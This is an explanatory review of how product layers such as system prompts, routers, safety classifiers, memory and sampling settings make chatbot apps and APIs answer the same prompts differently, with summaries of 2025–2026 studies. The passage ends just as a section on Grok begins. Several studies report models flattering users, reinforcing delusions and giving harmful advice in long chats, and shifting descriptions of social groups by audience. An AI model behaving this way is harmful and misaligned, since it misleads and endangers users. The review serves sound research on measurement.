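# Separating the model from the surrounding product when studying AI through apps and APIs

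## What stands between a prompt and a reply

A large language model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict how a text is likely to continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around such models, and researchers in many fields now test them by sending in questions and recording the replies. Few of these researchers have the weights. Most type into an app or use a program to send requests to a company's servers. Either way, other software acts on the question before it reaches the weights and on the reply afterwards, so a study of the weights must also account for everything around them. Below, *model* means one fixed set of weights, and *product layers* means everything else that acts on a request or a reply.

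### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The question "Is my business plan good?" comes to about six. Given the tokens so far, the weights yield a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

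Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose the reply so far is "Your plan looks" and only three tokens can come next: "promising" with a score of 2, "risky" with 1 and "incomplete" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probability of "promising" rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so software handles that setting by picking the most likely token every time. A related setting, top_p, excludes the least likely tokens. With top_p at 0.9 and the temperature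 at 1, "promising" and "risky" together cover more than 90 percent, so "incomplete" can no longer appear. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, drawing "risky" once can change the rest of the reply, even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same.

Many current models also write reasoning before they answer, and the user never sees most of it. A setting for reasoning effort, or "thinking level", controls how long this reasoning may be.

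The weights take in a single sequence of tokens. A company's instructions, a remembered fact about the user, a web page and the user's question all arrive in that sequence, with markers to show where each part begins. A product layer can therefore change a reply a good deal just by adding text, without changing the weights.

### Checkpoints, endpoints and names

Companies train a model in stages and save versions of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can use a model through four access routes. They can write programs that send requests through a company's API (application programming interface) to an address called an endpoint, which returns the hosted model's answers. They can use the company's app, its consumer product on the web or a phone. They can use a third-party provider, a company that hosts models on its own servers whether or not it trained them. For some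 models, they can also download the weights and run them on their own hardware.

A request to an endpoint names a model, but the name doesn't always determine which checkpoint answers. A snapshot name is meant to stay with one checkpoint, while the checkpoint behind an alias can change. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that the alias `gpt-5.6` sent requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. On 7 October, OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, which points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, but it is an alias as defined here.

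A model's name is not a reliable guide to whether its weights are fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot with fixed weights, though its name has the same form. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, and says it is a common misconception that the newer names can point to different snapshots over time.

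### One question through an app

Suppose a bakery owner has described her plan to a chat app and now types "Is my business plan good?" Companies do not publish the full path a message takes, and some steps probably overlap. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into nine layers, which differ slightly from the nine steps below.

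The first layer between a prompt and a reply is the user's account settings. ChatGPT users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down across all their chats and pick a personality, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI describes the "Friendly" personality as warm and chatty and the "Candid" one as direct about risks and gaps, so the same business plan could get considerably different feedback depending on which is selected.

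The app then supplies hidden instructions in a system prompt, text placed before the user's first message. Claude's apps do this in every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, though the company publishes only one of the versions in use. The English prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, title in Indonesian) instructs the model to use a warm tone, keep answers brief, and respond to financial questions with facts instead of confident recommendations.

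The app also sends the earlier messages of the chat, without which the model would have no plan to judge. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may add details from past chats, saved memories, files or connected email, and the list of sources it shows under a reply may be incomplete.

The request then goes through input checks. A safety classifier, a separate automatic check, scans the request and can block it or trigger another action. In Claude's apps, Anthropic can insert a reminder to the model when a classifier flags a request. A question about a bakery will rarely trigger these checks.

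Software called a router may choose which model answers a message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in late November 2026 ChatGPT used GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-6 Sol for subscribers who had selected GPT-6. If a subscriber had reached a usage limit, ChatGPT might continue with another model. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also switch models automatically for safety.

Serving software then runs the chosen model. It queues the request, groups it with other people's requests, reuses stored calculations where it can, and samples tokens with settings the company picked.

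The model may call tools such as web search, and their results are added to the sequence as more tokens. Memory can affect these results. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a search query, so two users who ask the same question could get answers based on different web pages.

Output checks work like input checks, except that the classifier reads the reply and can stop it. As the last step, the app displays the reply, turning formatting marks into headings and tables and adding citations. With GPT-6 in ChatGPT, an answer can also include visuals and interactive elements. A researcher who copies the text into a spreadsheet will lose these.

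### The same question through an API

In a bare API call, a program sends only a model's name and the question, so several of the nine steps do not happen.

| Step in the app | In a bare API call |
|---|---|
| Account settings | Gone; personality and tone settings belong to the app |
| Hidden instructions | The app's system prompt is gone; the researcher can write another |
| Memory and history | Gone, unless the program sends earlier messages itself |
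| Input checks | Remain |
| Choice of model | The request names it, though an alias leaves the checkpoint to the company |
| Serving software | Remains |
| Tools | Gone, unless the request turns them on |
| Output checks | Remain |
| Display | Gone; the program receives raw text and data |

The bakery owner would notice the loss of conversation history first. The model would receive only her one question, without a plan, so the sensible reply would be to ask for one.

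The remaining steps are easy to forget because researchers cannot turn most of them on or off. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as parts of the infrastructure around its fixed weights, and warns that updates to this infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behavior while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes another system, used with GPT-6 Astra, that monitors for misalignment (roughly, conduct at odds with what people intended) and raises alerts. It runs asynchronously, so it does not delay the exchange.

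Even when a researcher adds nothing to the prompt, an API call still uses default settings. If a request leaves out the temperature, the endpoint fills in a value. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* gives this as one reason why a prompt can produce different text on the company's test page and through its API. It also lists differences in the prompt itself, since one extra space or line break can be enough to change the output. Researchers who run downloaded weights on their own machines can inspect and control far more of this, but they still have to choose serving software and sampling settings.

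### Confounds

A confound is a factor that changes a result and that the researcher mistakes for the thing under study. Say a researcher submits a hundred weak business plans to Claude's app, gets kind words about most of them, and reports that "the model" flatters users. Training may have taught the model to flatter, but every request also carried a system prompt with an instruction to be warm, and that instruction may have produced the flattery. The researcher can't separate the two explanations without also testing requests that lack the instruction.

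Repeating the same request a thousand times would average out random variation in sampling, but it would not show whether the instruction matters, because every request would still include it. To test that, a researcher can send the same plans to the same model snapshot with the same settings, including the sentence about warmth in one set of requests and omitting it from the other. An API allows this because the researcher writes the system prompt. If the model still praises the plans without the sentence, the sentence was not needed to produce the praise.

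Researchers also can't safely guess how a hidden instruction will affect replies. The passage in Anthropic's prompt that calls for warmth also instructs Claude to be willing to push back and be honest, so the prompt as a whole could make the praise stronger or weaker. Researchers can make the opposite mistake too. A researcher who finds no flattery through the API and concludes that app users meet none has ignored the product layer, which might produce it.

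What a claim about "the model" refers to is a separate question. Apps and APIs give measurably different results on the same prompts, but researchers mostly use APIs, for good practical reasons.

One barrier between a prompt and a reply is cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for batched requests. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $250, or $125 in a batch, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens.

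Apps also restrict automation more than APIs do. The lowest API usage tier for the same model allows 5,000 requests a minute. Apps are built for people typing, and companies discourage automating them. OpenAI, for example, tells customers that the ChatGPT Enterprise services agreement prohibits automatic or programmatic extraction of data. When Wang and colleagues automated the apps, they limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. They describe audits of apps as brittle and hard to reproduce.

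APIs also expose some of the settings that apps hide, though fewer than they used to. A researcher can write the system prompt, choose a snapshot where one exists and set the reasoning effort. But OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and log probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities) from any GPT-6 request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra does not accept "none", so nobody outside the company can set its temperature or read its token probabilities, which are the closest view of the weights' own output that an API gives. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top_p, according to OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models. A study that needs to control the sampling can use one of the smaller GPT-6 models that accept "none", such as GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. It can also use another company's hosted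 model that still takes the settings. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues varied temperature and top_p through the APIs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can control the sampling directly.

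## How far apps and APIs differ on the same prompts

Most people use these models through apps. Researchers can test whether API results also hold in apps by sending the same prompts through an app and the API. Few studies have done this, and most of them date from 2026.

### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, between March and May 2026. They tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. Each system answered the same questions from nine benchmarks, five times in the app and five times through the API.

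Six of the benchmarks are standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, cut down to a total of 858 questions. They include GSM8K (school mathematics) and WinoGrande, where the model must decide which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. The other three are BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions; and AITA, a test of flattery. AITA uses 100 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum judged the author to be in the right. It pairs each post with a rewritten version in which the author is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it sides with the author both times.

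The team tried to remove the differences between apps and APIs that it could control. It opened new accounts, turned off memory and started a fresh chat for every question. It disabled tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where it could only add an instruction not to search. Its software waited until every app window and API connection was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that a company's update was unlikely to affect only the app or only the API. Before scoring, the team converted the app's replies to plain text.

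The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 5.6). All seven scored higher through the API, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking).

The gap varies widely around these averages. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API led in 52, the app led in seven, and four were tied. The app's three largest leads were all with GPT-5.3 Instant: about 3 points on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios, 3 on AITA and 2.5 on BBQ. The AITA lead just misses statistical significance. Some of the API's leads were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 73 percent of the AITA pairs through the API and only 44 percent in the app. GPT-5.4 Thinking got 94 percent of WinoGrande right through the API and 75 percent in the app, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast also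 scored 19 points lower in the app, on AITA.

AITA raises the average considerably. Across the other eight benchmarks, the mean gap is about 2.3 points. The gap is only 0.3 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, so API results would have given a nearly accurate picture of the apps' science knowledge. However, they would have understated the apps' flattery for six of the seven systems.

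The apps were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured this with test-retest agreement, the average probability that two runs of the same question, through the same access route, are both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly in four out of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs are both right and none are both wrong, so agreement on that question is 60 percent. A question that the system gets wrong every time scores 100 percent, since only consistency counts. Agreement averaged 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent in the app. The widest difference was for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, with 95.9 percent through the API and 77.5 percent in the app. A researcher who wants equally precise results from an app will probably need more repeated runs.

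Many people use benchmarks to rank models, so it also matters whether the order survives a change of route. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's rank in the app and its rank through the API. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With seven systems, one swap between neighbours gives 0.96, which is the value for both AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The mean across the nine benchmarks was 0.52, and the lowest values were 0.07 for GSM8K and 0.11 for MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

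The low values are less alarming than they look because MMLU scores all fell between about 92 and 96 percent, so a shift of a point or two was enough to reorder the systems. Scores on AA-Omniscience ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, and the systems kept their order. Still, many leaderboards rank models by margins as small as those on MMLU.

Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that changing the access route can lower scores as much as going back a full version. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction, which is close to GPT-5.4 Thinking's gap between API and app. But the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the 4.5-point average shows how much two versions can differ but is little evidence of how much an upgrade helps.

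### Trying to rebuild the app through the API

Researchers could fix the gap themselves if it came from settings they can copy. The most obvious such setting is the system prompt, which a bare API call lacks. Wang and colleagues added system prompts that others had circulated publicly to API requests for five of the seven systems, though these prompts may be incomplete or out of date.

Test-retest agreement for these systems fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, most of the way to the app's level, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the average accuracy gap shrank by only 0.1 points, and 22 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant difference.

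The individual results behind that average are mixed. On WinoGrande, adding the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's API score from 97 to 92 percent, matching its app. On HellaSwag, it lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's from 88 to 63 percent, further from the app's 91. On AITA, the prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 flatter less through the API, but its app flattered more than the API did with or without the prompt. The circulated prompts clearly change behavior, but adding one can move API results further from the app's as easily as closer to them.

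Sampling settings had less effect. The team varied temperature and top_p for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and none of the eight tests showed a significant change in accuracy. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. These tests left out WinoGrande and AITA, where the largest gaps appeared, so the settings could still matter there.

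Wang and colleagues then sorted the layers between prompt and reply by what their experiment could establish about each.

| Treatment | Layers | Could they explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Prompt text, user settings and chat history, tools, display | Largely ruled out, though a company may filter replies before they reach the screen |
| Partly controlled | Account and routing | Possibly; the team could not see hidden routing or trials of new features |
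| Varied | System prompt, sampling and reasoning settings | In part; they shifted some results but did not close the gap |
| Unobservable | Serving software, checkpoint | Yes |

To check the partly controlled layer, they also sent the BBQ questions to each of four systems from three accounts and found no reliable difference between accounts. Routing by account is therefore a less likely cause, at least for those questions.

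The most serious problem is that companies do not reveal which checkpoint answers in an app, so the team matched each app to an endpoint by model name and public documentation. The nearest match for GPT-5.3 Instant was `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, an alias. If an app and its matched endpoint run different checkpoints, part of the gap is a difference between two models, and copying the system prompt would not remove it. The 3.4-point gap reflects every difference between two products sold under one model name, possibly including the weights.

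### Long conversations about delusions

Benchmark questions get one reply, but in a conversation each reply shapes the user's next message, so a difference between the app and the API can affect every later turn. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the app and half through the API.

The study used 14 opening messages. In one, the writer believes that overheard conversations and advertisements are answering their thoughts; in another, the writer suspects that redacted vaccine contracts hide something. A separate model, Kimi K2, wrote the later messages in the role of a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. Research assistants pasted these into the app by hand. For each conversation, two assistants marked every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation,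 reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help), and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, app | ChatGPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| Helpful behavior | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |

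ChatGPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the app. It regularly suggested outside help in the app but almost never did through the API. The gap was widest early in the conversation and closed by about the fifteenth turn, so a shorter test would have shown a larger difference. ChatGPT-5 did slightly better through the API.

The ChatGPT-4o result is much firmer than the ChatGPT-5 result. For ChatGPT-4o, the gap in harmful behavior is more than two and a half times the standard error. For ChatGPT-5, the gap is only 0.31, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42 on the two scores, so it could easily be due to chance. The sample was small, at fourteen conversations per condition, and the graders often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For harmful advice alone, the correlation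 was below 0.1. Still, the main results held whichever human grader Kirgis and colleagues used, and also when GPT-5 did the grading.

At least two factors other than the model's weights could explain ChatGPT-4o's milder behavior in the app. First, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that this happens through the API. If ChatGPT did this during the tests, another model wrote some of the replies attributed to ChatGPT-4o. Second, the researchers sent their API requests through OpenRouter, so another company's software sat between them and the endpoint.

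The same team found a change over time that was larger than either gap between routes. Spiral-Bench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages, had tested the same two endpoints in mid-August 2025, and the team repeated the test in early October. In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` produced roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October the ratio had reversed. Both results come from the same 14 openings, graded by GPT-5. The ChatGPT-4o endpoint scored about the same in both months, so a change in the test itself is less likely to explain the reversal.

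OpenAI described `gpt-5-chat-latest` as pointing to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so a new checkpoint is one plausible explanation, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. A researcher who tested one route in August and the other in October could have found a huge apparent gap between app and API even if the two were identical on any given day. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by synchronising their submissions.

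### Moderation depends on who judges it

Public-facing apps might also be more cautious about sensitive subjects. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 prompts on topics such as religion, politics, sexuality and hate, ranging from a question about Tiananmen Square to open expressions of hatred. During one week in October 2025, they sent each prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the app and once through the API.

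Two of the researchers together read each pair of replies and decided whether one was more moderated, for example because it refused, filtered or hedged more. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same pairs separately. The table gives the percentage of statements for which each judge found one route more moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: app more | Gemini: API more | ChatGPT: app more | ChatGPT: API more |
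|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps consistently moderate more than the APIs. All three judges lean that way, but by such different amounts that the size of the effect is unclear. Claude rated ChatGPT's app as more restrictive than its API for 78 of 100 statements. The human readers rated the app as more restrictive for three statements and the API for one, which is no evidence of a difference. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was only 0.04 between the humans and Claude on ChatGPT's moderation, and no higher than 0.28 for any pair of judges on this question.

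A fourth judge, a small classifier, labeled each reply on its own as moderated or not. As expected, it flagged more of ChatGPT's replies in the app (86 percent) than through the API (26 percent). For Gemini, however, it flagged more through the API (89 percent) than in the app (78 percent). In both cases it flagged more replies on the route where replies were longer. ChatGPT wrote about twice as much in the app as through the API, while Gemini wrote a third more through the API. Longer replies have more room for warnings and caveats, so the classifier may have been picking up length as much as moderation.

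The study gives some reason to suspect that the apps are more cautious, but its design can't confirm it. It collected one reply per statement on each route, so it can't distinguish a lasting difference from random variation, and it included no harmless statements for comparison. It gives a stronger reason to check the judge before trusting a percentage.

### Wording, search and sources

Some of the disagreement between an app and an API would also appear if a researcher asked the app the same question twice. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They compared GPT-5.3 Instant in logged-out ChatGPT with `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` through the API. They asked 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, three times in each condition, with web search on and off.

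With search off, two API replies to the same SafetyBench question chose different answers 4.3 percent of the time, and two app replies did so 8.2 percent of the time. An app reply and an API reply differed 10.3 percent of the time. Switching between the app and the API added some disagreement, but most of it would have occurred anyway. A study that compares one app reply with one API reply and attributes every mismatch to the switch will therefore overstate its effect.

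With search off, the app's accuracy on SafetyBench was 85.9 percent, 2.6 points below the API's 88.5. Turning search on reversed the order, because the API's accuracy fell to 80.6 percent while the app's fell only to 84.4.

The app and the API differed more in wording than in their answers. On SafetyBench without search, 39 percent of API replies gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5 percent of app replies. Encarnación and colleagues also measured word overlap, the share of all the words in two replies that appear in both. For replies to the same question, the average overlap was 0.77 between two API replies, 0.48 between two app replies, and only 0.16 between an API reply and an app reply. With search on, only about 4 percent of all the web addresses cited in reply to a question appeared in both the app and the API.

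Health questions show a similar pattern. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 questions from real patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through the app and three times each through the API. With GPT-5.3, the app's replies were longer than the API's (377 words against 268), easier to read and much more heavily formatted. They ended with a question or an offer of further help 98 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the API. Most of these differences reversed with GPT-5.4. The app's replies were harder to read, had fewer headings and lists, and invited the user to continue less often than the API's, which nearly always did. The app's replies were still slightly longer, but only because each opened with a short preamble about how the model would approach the question.

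The medical content changed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each reply added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, the overlap between two replies was 0.65 within a route and 0.62 across routes. The levels of care that replies mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly between routes. Cited web pages again differed more. For GPT-5.4, they overlapped by about 17.5 percent within a route and 10.9 percent across routes. The API might therefore be adequate for studying whether ChatGPT mentions the right diagnosis, but it would not be for studying whether patients can understand the advice or where the advice comes from.

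Studies of AI and news may focus on which sources a chatbot cites. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (2025), compared the sources ChatGPT cites in its web app and through the API. They collected more than 24,000 answers in German-speaking countries over five weeks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Two news sites owned by Axel Springer, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13 percent of the references in the app and 2 percent through the API. Welt.de was the most cited source in the app but ranked 61st in the API. Public broadcasters made up 34.6 percent of sources in the app and 12.2 percent in the API, where answers cited encyclopedias and little-known sites more often.

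Axel Springer licenses its content to OpenAI, but the comparison can't establish that the app favors Springer's sites for that reason. The app's sources also matched the most popular German news outlets more closely in general than the API's did, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the app or the API selects what it cites. Still, a researcher who had used only the API would have wrongly concluded that Springer's sites rarely appear in the news answers people get in the ChatGPT app.

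### Size and direction

On questions with a right answer, app and API scores usually differ by a few percentage points. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but seldom enough to make a strong model look weak. Some gaps are much larger. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 19 points on a fill-in-the-blank test, which would have been hard to predict. Style and cited sources differ more, and more consistently, than the answers do.

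For ordinary users the gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because the benchmark and health comparisons kept memory and personal history out of the app. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers to fill in psychological questionnaires, then had the volunteers' own chat apps answer the same questionnaires with memory functions available. They reported correlations between the volunteers' answers and their apps' answers. Fifteen people are too few to estimate the strength of the effect, and the design does not separate the app's influence from the user's.

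The direction of the gap between app and API is less predictable than its size. The API scored higher on most benchmarks, but ChatGPT-4o did much worse through the API in conversations about delusions, and the style differences on health questions reversed from one model version to the next. Two studies also found opposite gaps for the same model on the same benchmark. Testing GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ, Wang and colleagues found the app 2.5 points above the API, while Encarnación and colleagues, with search off, found it 2.8 points below, a difference that narrowly misses significance. The first team used paid accounts and the second used none, and they drew different samples of questions. Either difference might explain the conflict, or the product may have changed between the two tests. Researchers therefore can't subtract 3.4 points from an API score and report the result as the app's.

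## Hidden system prompts

The system prompt is one product layer that could make an app's replies differ from an API's. It is the easiest of these layers to experiment on, because an API lets researchers write their own system prompt. A sentence or two in it can change a model's political answers, apparent personality and descriptions of other people. But researchers usually don't have the exact text that a company's app sends.

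### How a system prompt works

The markers in the sequence of tokens show who each part comes from: the company or developer, the user, or the model itself. Developers call this pattern of markers a chat template. The system prompt normally comes first, then the user's message, then a marker that opens the model's turn. The weights predict each token of the reply from everything before it:

p(next token | system prompt, user's message, reply so far)

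A change to the system prompt can therefore shift the probability of every token in the reply. In the earlier business plan example, "promising" had a probability of 67 percent and "risky" had 24 percent. Suppose an instruction to be blunt raises the score of "risky" by 1.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of "risky" then rises to 59 percent, and that of "promising" falls to 36 percent.

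Companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's published order, which puts OpenAI's own instructions first, the developer's second and the user's last. Because models learn this order in training and nothing in their architecture enforces it, they sometimes fail to follow it, especially in long conversations.

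The markers themselves also affect how a model behaves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied how small open models describe themselves. Without the chat template, the tuned models lost most of their trained way of talking about themselves and behaved more like models that had never learned to chat. Dropping the template had a larger effect than any rewording of the questions. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), so the effect may differ in current commercial models. Still, a researcher who runs downloaded weights without the template is testing the model under different conditions from those chat users encounter.

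### What an app's prompt contains

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, shows how many research questions a consumer app's instructions can touch.

| Subject | What Anthropic's prompt contains | What it could affect in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model's name, and a list of Anthropic's products | Whether the model knows what it is |
| Date | The current date and time, and the end of its reliable knowledge (May 2026) | Answers about recent events |
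| Wording | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Word counts and style |
| Malicious code | Decline to write or explain it, even for education | Refusal rates |
| Politics | Be cautious about sharing opinions on contested topics | Measures of political leaning |
| Mental health | Avoid safety assessment questions if the user may be in crisis | Ratings of crisis advice |

Some system prompt rules belong to the product, so a refusal in the app might reflect one of them. For example, Claude may explain that claude.ai doesn't permit work on malicious code, even for legitimate purposes.

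System prompts also change when models do. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that the Fable 5.1 prompt had a long new section against reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books. A researcher who used the app to test which model repeats more copyrighted text would be comparing the prompts as well as the models.

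Published system prompts leave out most of the instructions for tools. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared the published prompts for five Claude models with longer versions that other people had circulated. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the circulated ones 20,215. About 57 percent of the words in the circulated versions dealt with tools, compared with 17 percent in the published ones. For safety, the figures were 9 and 35 percent. These shares are rough because the software that sorted the text agreed with a reference label for only 35 of 48 sample passages. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the longer versions are genuine, but for four of the five models, the circulated version contained at least 76 percent of the published one's five-word sequences. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38 percent.

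### Experiments that vary the prompt

To find out whether models treat the same fact differently in a system prompt and in a user's message, Neumann and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They described the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness, and asked the model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Software then scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, the researchers compared the scores s across all audiences i:

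B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)

A high value means the model describes the same group much more negatively to some audiences than to others. The researchers averaged B over all the described groups, once with the audience named in the system prompt and once with it named in the user's message. The table shows the first average minus the second.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
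| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did, and the difference was bigger for each company's larger model. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as protecting an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did.

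In a second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D and imitated Black American speech. When the user's message gave the same identity, the model ranked them A, B, C, D and answered in standard English. The two rankings agree on five of six pairs, so τ is 0.67. In five of the six models, naming the audience in the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message.

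However, the experiment changed the wording as well as the position, so it does not isolate the effect of position. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist." The system prompt named the audience and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could easily explain the partisan descriptions and the imitated speech. A cleaner test would put identical sentences in both places. The results still show that a short system prompt can change descriptions and decisions a good deal.

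Other researchers have given models whole personas, with similar results for politics. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), personas changed every tested open-weight model's score on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. The larger models moved across a wider range of positions. Persona descriptions with right-wing authoritarian cues moved all the models in that direction, while left-libertarian cues had mixed effects. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites Bućan and colleagues, who found that once a system prompt contains a persona, the persona rather than the model determines the political answer.

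Prompts can also change a model's personality scores. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers specified one of the "Big Five" personality traits in the prompt, and the model's dialogue usually scored higher on that trait. The increase was clear for openness and neuroticism but weaker for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to predict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers 13 open-weight models with agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but the relationship was absent or reversed in others. In a few models, an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt.

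These experiments show how far a prompt can move a model, but a typical consumer app's prompt may move it much less, because such prompts rarely assign a strong ideology or personality. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, came closer to real use by including the system prompt from xAI's Grok 4 in their tests. They asked a model general questions about politics and society under two prompts, turned the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the two sets were on average. They then shuffled replies between the sets many times to see how often chance would produce so large a difference. For Grok 4, the test flagged all 37 cases in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it had stayed the same. The test can't show which way the answers moved, and a new checkpoint could also trigger it.

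### Grok in May and July 2025

Twice in 2025, faulty instructions changed what xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X. Both cases resemble natural experiments, in which one factor changes outside a researcher's control while others stay the same.

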